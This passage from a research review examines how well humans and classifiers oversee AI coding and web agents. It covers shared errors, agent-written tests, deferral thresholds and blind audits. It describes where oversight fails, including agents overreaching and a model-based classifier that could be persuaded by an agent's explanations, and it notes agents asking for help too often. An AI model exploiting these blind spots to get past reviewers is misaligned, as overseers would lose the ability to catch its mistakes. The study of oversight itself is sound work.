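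Learning about their mistakes seems to have helped participants. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though their confidence hardly changed. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but more of these checks addressed the actual requirements, and participants interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

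A visible failure had a less certain effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is consistent with one success restoring trust, but the second figure comes from just six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

### When the agent supplies the evidence

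Several participants in this study trusted the supplied checks, and at least one asked the agent to write more tests and then ran them. Experienced developers do similar things in their daily work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, in July and August 2025. Many relied on shortcuts because reviewing all of an agent's code took too long. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's own summary of its changes. Some simply trusted the agent when they didn't know a programming library.

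These shortcuts save time, and some developers did read every line of important code. But a plan, a summary and a set of tests written by the agent all depend on its understanding of the task. Suppose the agent that wants to delete old_addresses writes tests to confirm that the shop works without the table. It tests the programs it found in the shop's code, which don't include the warehouse's label program, and they all pass. An engineer who approves the deletion because the tests passed has added almost no evidence to what the agent already had.

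The more of an agent's mistakes carry over into the tests it writes, the less a passing test tells an engineer about whether a change is correct. Suppose that 90 of 100 changes are correct and always pass, and that independently written tests catch 80% of the wrong ones. Two wrong changes then pass, so a change that passes is right 97.8% of the time. Now suppose that the agent writes the tests, and that half of its wrong changes come from a misunderstanding that also shapes the tests. All five of those pass, along with one of the other five, so a change that passes is right only 93.8% of the time. If every mistake carried over, all 100 changes would pass and the figure would be 90%, the same as with no tests. Giving the agent's own tests as much weight as independent ones is an error called correlation neglect.

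One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Asking two agents is better than asking one agent twice, but two models can easily share an error. In Shi and colleagues' data, two models' errors correlated more strongly with each other than with the errors of unaided people.

The problem also affects people who examine an agent's work in detail. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, looks up information on websites and shows a record of its steps with screenshots. In one task, participants used it to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the price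 for a child and estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One participant described the limits of checking an agent's sources by saying, "We can only validate by the path they go through". If the agent never opened the page with the right price, its record contains nothing that contradicts the wrong price.

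For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant steps. Participants judged equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, some with the old interface and some with the new one. Their accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but with 12 people that change was too small to be meaningful.

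Judging by the detailed results, the new interface didn't help participants find more errors. With each interface, they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%). Their accuracy rose slightly only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one. They recognised errors somewhat faster with the new interface, but they were also more confident when they missed one, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the old interface.

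The researchers based the list of requirements on the agent's own record, which may explain this. A requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met appeared with a green tick. The interface made the agent's evidence easier to read but added no new evidence. Participants could also search the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which probably helped them with both interfaces.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier that a dangerous action was safe. The classifier did worse on real overreaching actions when it also received the explanations and tool output. This suggests that hiding an agent's reasoning can make a reviewer more independent, although the reviewer here was a model, not a person.

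In most of its remaining mistakes, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who reads the request can immediately say whether they agreed.

One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed would be willing to stop reading generated code altogether if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. This would keep the agent's misunderstandings out of the tests, but not those of the people who check them. If none of those people has heard of the label program, the deletion will pass their tests too.

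## Tests of policies that decide when to ask

A developer who has to approve every routine action may let most of the dangerous ones through. An agent that asked less often might get more careful answers, but it would have to choose its questions well before anyone knows who is right.

### Learning which cases to hand over

In learning to defer, a system learns from past cases which new cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the joint training of a predictor and a deferral rule to work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016, and credits Madras and colleagues with taking the human expert's decisions into account. Training usually requires the person's answer and the right answer for each past case. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, so researchers train the system to minimise a smoother function instead.

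*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives the ideal rule, which is to defer to a person when they are more likely than the model to be right about the case. This is the selective rule from the earlier calculations, with no penalty for asking. A person can do better than an ideally trained model only by having information about the case that the model lacks.

A common shortcut, called selective prediction, is to defer whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold, regardless of how well the person would do on those cases. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 migrations of three kinds, and its confidence matches its accuracy on each kind.

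| Migrations | Number | Agent right | Engineer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program assembles the table's name while it runs | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| The warehouse uses the table | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| All others | 800 | 760 | 650 |

The agent is again right on 90% of all migrations and the engineer on 80%. If the engineer has time for 100 questions, an agent that uses a confidence threshold will ask about the assembled names, where it is least sure, and the team will lose five correct decisions. Asking about the warehouse tables instead would gain 15 correct decisions. A higher threshold that covered both kinds would gain ten, but the agent would have to ask twice as many questions.

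*System Switch* (2026) found a similar loss with models in both roles. A fast model passed its least confident decisions to a slower one. When the slower model reasoned before answering, this improved accuracy by 0.15 more than passing on decisions at random. Without reasoning, the slower model shared the fast model's bias towards a particular kind of wrong answer, and the advantage shrank to 0.07. The slower model was also less accurate without reasoning (58% against 69%), so the shared bias may not explain the whole difference.

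Even an ideal deferral rule can waste information, because it hands over the whole decision. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a model can use vital signs to narrow four possible labels to two, and a medical history that only the expert can obtain determines which of those is correct. A model that receives the history as an extra input is always correct. A system that must choose between the model's answer and the expert's can't combine the vital signs with the history.

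### A threshold that worked

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a confidence threshold on fact-checking. The threshold produced a larger gain than the routers in the later studies by Xu, Shi and their colleagues. The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Specially trained raters, three per sentence, had labelled each one accurate or inaccurate.

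The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. 475 people recruited online judged the sentences without the AI's help, and the majority verdict counted as the human answer. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

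| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92.3% | 82.2% |

Taking the human answer on the 280 uncertain sentences and the AI's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The policy worked because people's accuracy was only 11 points lower on the uncertain sentences than on the others, while the AI's was 32 points lower.

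The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, and people were right on 71.3% of them compared with 60.5% for the model, so asking people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. If people had kept their overall accuracy of 80.6% on these sentences, the gain would have been 2.9 points. The shared difficulty therefore removed nearly half of the possible gain. The loss may have been larger, because the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same majority vote, which would put the possible gain at 3.5 points.

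Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing one exact threshold.

### Evidence without a verdict

Since the AI was wrong on four in ten of the uncertain sentences, showing people its output could easily have made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of about 72 raters each, all drawn from the same pool. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. The 45% figure and the phi values can be calculated from the published accuracies.

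| What people saw | All 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | φ with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.10 |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 0.17 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 0.44 |

Unaided raters' errors on these sentences were almost unrelated to the AI's. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised the correlation to 0.44, about the level that Shi and colleagues found between unaided committees and models across their tasks. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, because people also followed the AI when it was right.

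Only the combination of search results and quotes improved accuracy by more than chance could explain. It helped where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. Search results alone made little difference (68.7% accuracy), probably because people had to find the relevant passages themselves. Another group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, which neither misled nor helped them (64.9% accuracy). Other raters still followed the AI's wrong verdicts when offered a bonus for accuracy.

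For an agent, this suggests sending the engineer the relevant log entries with the question and leaving out "I think we can delete it." However, the quotes in this experiment came word for word from web pages, and the raters could search further. An agent that selects a quote from an outdated wiki page passes on the page's error even if it doesn't state a conclusion.

Jain and colleagues then collected more judgements from raters who had search results and quotes, and took majority votes again. The majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, and combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy overall, two points above the result with unaided raters. But this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, and many of them had become better at the task.

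By the third wave of experiments, practice had raised unaided individuals' accuracy on all the sentences to 82.7%, from 75.1% in the first wave. The threshold policy did about as well with unaided majorities (90.3%) as with majorities who had seen the evidence (90.5%), so practice may account for much of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. People who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now did worse on the uncertain sentences than people who saw nothing (70.0% against 74.1%), so a policy tuned on inexperienced reviewers can become a poor one as they learn.

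### A second opinion after a disagreement

A confidence threshold misses the mistakes an agent makes confidently. The hybrid confirmation tree of Berger and colleagues relies instead on disagreements between a person and an AI, which a second person then settles. If everyone's errors are independent, the AI has accuracy *a* and each person has accuracy *h*, the procedure is right with probability

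*ah* + (1 − *a*)*h*² + *a*(1 − *h*)*h*

The term *ah* covers cases where the AI and the first person are both right. The other two terms cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. No term covers cases that the AI and the first person both get wrong, because their agreement ends the process before the second person sees the case.

Even an infallible second person can't raise accuracy above 100% minus the joint error. For the 90% accurate agent and the 80% accurate engineer, that ceiling is 98% with independent errors, 93.2% at a phi of 0.4 and 90% at total overlap. As the overlap grows, the procedure becomes less useful, but the second person also has fewer disputes to settle. The number falls from 26 per 100 cases with independent errors to 16.4 at a phi of 0.4 and ten at total overlap.

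Berger and colleagues used a simple copying model to analyse correlation. The AI and the second person each copy the first person's answer with some probability and otherwise answer independently. Higher copying probabilities produce a higher Cohen's kappa, and the model lets the overlap between people vary separately from the overlap between people and the AI.

If the agent's errors are independent of the first engineer's but the two engineers' errors have a kappa of 0.4, the formulas give an accuracy of 87.7%, compared with 92.8% with an independent second engineer and 90% for the agent alone. Accuracy is lower because the agent is right in most disputes with the first engineer, and the second engineer often repeats the first one's mistake. If the agent's errors also have a phi of 0.4 with the first engineer's, accuracy falls to 86.0%.

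In the simulations, the procedure beat both the AI and a majority vote of three people only under limited conditions, mostly when the AI was slightly more accurate than the people and the correlations were low. When correlations were high on both sides, the procedure never beat both the AI and the majority vote.

The six datasets covered skin cancer (two sets of images), deepfake videos, criminal rearrests and geopolitical forecasts (two sets of questions). The procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people that stopped as soon as two agreed, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat majority votes of up to 15 people, but it did not beat the machine alone. Berger and colleagues' model predicted both results from the correlations they measured.

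Berger and colleagues recommend the procedure for decisions that people can't or won't leave to a machine, since at least one person always approves the outcome. But when that person makes the same error as the machine, they approve a mistake. The procedure also requires a person to judge every case, which is a drawback for an agent meant to interrupt people less.

Making the AI more cautious can send some shared errors to the second person. Berger and colleagues vary how much evidence the AI needs before it gives one answer instead of the other. An agent could, for example, vote to keep a table unless it was almost certain that nothing used it. It would then disagree more often with an engineer who wrongly wanted to delete old_addresses, and a colleague would look at the case. But it would also disagree more often about tables that really are unused.

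### How the choice of cases changes the answers

A query policy changes the mix of cases that people see, which can affect how well they judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed that three standard deferral methods send people a disproportionate share of rare cases. In a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images, the methods deferred roughly 10% of all images but 38% to 48% of the rare ones. Deferring rare cases is sensible because the model has seen few examples of them, but it gives the person a long run of similar cases.

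To test how such a run affects people, 226 participants sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some participants saw equal numbers of each, some saw 90% smooth images, and others saw 90% non-smooth images. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly in the balanced group, 62% when most galaxies were smooth, and 79% when most were not. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% to 66% in the other two.

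The participants probably hadn't become worse at telling galaxies apart. Those who saw mostly smooth galaxies were right on 62% of the smooth ones and 86% of the others, an unweighted average of 74%, which is almost the same as in the balanced group. Their answers seem to have shifted towards an even split, which lowers accuracy when the true split is nine to one. Pesenti and colleagues compare this to students who doubt a correct answer after ticking the same letter several times in a row. In an exploratory analysis of the unbalanced groups, people who gave a different answer after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong.

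An engineer whose agent asks only about suspicious deletions could make the same mistake. After rejecting eight in a row, they may approve the ninth because it seems unlikely that all nine are bad. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they didn't test this. Their participants were not experts, and experts who know how often each kind of case occurs may react differently. Still, a designer can't assume that accuracy measured on one mix of cases will hold for the mix a query policy selects.

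### Correcting an answer instead of adopting it

A person whose errors follow a pattern can be useful even if their answers are often wrong. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. People who use its forecasts unchanged get poor results, but they can get good ones by subtracting the usual excess.

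Their system makes numerical predictions and can pay for an expert's answer. Its final prediction is

expert's answer + correction(expert's answer − own prediction)

The system learns a correction formula from earlier answers and their true outcomes, and finalizes it before it asks for the new answer. The correction depends on how far the expert and the system disagree, so it can also account for errors they share. In the earlier outage example, the agent estimated 60 minutes and the engineer 75. Subtracting four thirds of their 15-minute disagreement from the engineer's answer gives the best estimate, 55 minutes.

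The system has to decide whether an expert is worth asking while it is still learning how to correct that expert's answers. Its early corrections are poor, so the answers look less valuable than they will become, and a system that stopped asking at that point would not learn how valuable they could be. Montreuil and colleagues therefore add a bonus to the estimated value of asking when that estimate is still uncertain.

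One test compared the method with seven others that adopt an expert's answer unchanged, using one artificial series and three series of weather data. On each series, the method's total cost, counting prediction errors and fees for answers, was 2% to 7% lower than the best alternative's. When the fee rose fiftyfold on one series, the method went from asking 96% of the time to almost never asking.

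All the experts were prediction models or simulated sensors. The method assumes that asking doesn't change the answer, which fails if an engineer sees the agent's estimate and anchors on it. It also has to receive the true outcome every time, and it needs enough outcomes to recognise a pattern. The only way to correct a yes/no answer is to reverse it, which helps only in cases where the person is wrong more than half the time.

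### Whether models of agent questions include shared errors

Two models from 2026 deal specifically with agents that ask for help. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), the agent drafts an answer and then decides whether to seek support from a person or a tool. For questions with a definite answer, support counts as beneficial only if the draft was wrong and the supported answer is right. The best policy asks whenever the probability that support will be beneficial is above a threshold. The designer sets this threshold by choosing what share of the beneficial cases the agent may miss.

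This model accounts for shared errors without an explicit correlation. If the agent adopts the person's answer, asking is beneficial exactly when there is an opportunity, meaning that the agent is wrong and the person is right. Cases that both get wrong therefore don't count as beneficial, and an agent that followed the policy would learn not to ask about them.

The model leaves out the opposite case, in which the draft was right and the person's answer makes it wrong. Suppose that asking about one kind of migration corrects 30% of the agent's answers and makes none wrong, while asking about another corrects 35% and makes 40% wrong. The policy gives priority to the second kind, even though asking about it lowers accuracy by five points. Kiyani and colleagues also suggest a simpler measure for reliable sources of support, which counts any change in the answer as a benefit. If the engineer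 is unreliable, this measure would count harmful changes as benefits. They mention that a continuous measure of value could replace the yes/no one. Such a measure could give harmful answers a negative value.

The experiments covered medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, each with three language models as the agent. Agents left to decide for themselves asked too often. In all 12 combinations of task and model, a scoring rule that learned from the content of each request led to less asking than the agents' own decisions, without missing more of the cases where asking would have helped. A threshold on the agent's stated confidence was unreliable, and sometimes led to far more asking than the agent would have done. But the support consisted of test results, database queries, facts about a simulated home, or hints from a stronger model, and none of it came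 from a person who might share the agent's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues' model rules out shared errors because it treats both human answers and anything the agent finds by searching as correct. If the agent in the database example found the outdated wiki page, the model would count the search as successful. The question about old_addresses would then be settled, and any message still waiting for the engineer would be withdrawn.

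Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents share one person, scoring each task separately cannot always identify the best question to answer next, because the best choice depends on what else is waiting. They also show that an agent can be right to ask sooner if it has other work to do until the reply arrives. Their policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, and its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules. If people can be wrong, such a policy could use their time on urgent questions that they can answer no better than the agent.

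### Estimating the catch rate with blind audits

To choose a policy, a designer needs to know how often the person would be right when the agent is wrong. Ordinary records can't show this, because the agent asks only about selected cases and usually shows the person its proposal. Kiyani and colleagues' method deals with the selection by asking about a small random share of the cases below its threshold for asking. A team could use similar random sampling to measure shared errors.

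The agent records its own answer on every migration, and the team picks some migrations at random. An engineer answers an open question about each one, such as "Which programs read this table?", without seeing the agent's proposal. The team then finds the correct answer from a source that neither the agent nor the engineer used. Among the questions the agent got wrong, the share the engineer got right estimates the catch rate without anchoring. The rate in ordinary approvals will probably be lower, because engineers there see a proposal and may be tired of reading them.

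Such audits are inefficient because the team can measure the catch rate only on the agent's mistakes. If the agent is wrong on 5% of migrations, 400 audits yield about 20 mistakes. If the engineer is right on ten of them, the observed catch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%. The same audits include about 380 correct proposals, so they measure the false-rejection rate much better. If that rate is 5%, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

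That uncertainty can make it unclear whether the agent should ask. Suppose again that a bad deletion costs $1,000, blocking a good one costs $200 and each request for approval costs $10. With a false-rejection rate of 5%, asking for approval loses $4.50 per migration if the true catch rate is 30%, and gains $15.50 if it is 70%.

| Agent's error rate | Mistakes found in 400 audits | Audits needed for a margin of about 10 points |
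|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 960 |
| 5% | 20 | 1,920 |
| 1% | 4 | 9,600 |

A team needs even more audits to separate anchoring from blind spots, because it has to show the agent's proposal to a random half of the engineers and compare the two groups. In Shi and colleagues' data, committees were right on 37% of Sonnet's mistakes when unaided and on 21% when they saw candidate answers. A team would need about 120 mistakes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, or nearly 5,000 audits in total at a 5% error rate.

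Auditing uncertain cases more often finds more mistakes for the same effort. In the earlier example of 1,000 migrations, the agent made 80 of its 100 mistakes on the 200 it marked as uncertain. Auditing all 200 and 100 of the other 800 would find about 82 mistakes, compared with 30 from 300 random audits. To correct for the uneven sampling, the team would have to count each result from the confident group eight times. But only two or three of the 82 mistakes would come from that group, so the team would learn very little about the agent's confident errors, which a policy that asks only about uncertain cases never gives the engineer a chance to catch.

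The audits should also be mixed in with the engineer's ordinary questions and look like them, since people may take more care over a question they recognise as a test.

The reference used to check answers matters as much as the number of audits. If the team checks against the outdated wiki page, it will record some joint errors as cases where both were right. Suppose the agent makes 20 mistakes, the engineer is right on ten of them, and the check misses six of the ten joint errors. The team will then count only 14 mistakes and conclude that the engineer catches 71% of the agent's mistakes, when the true rate is 50%. Temporarily renaming a table and waiting to see which programs fail is slower, but it doesn't depend on what anyone has read or remembers.
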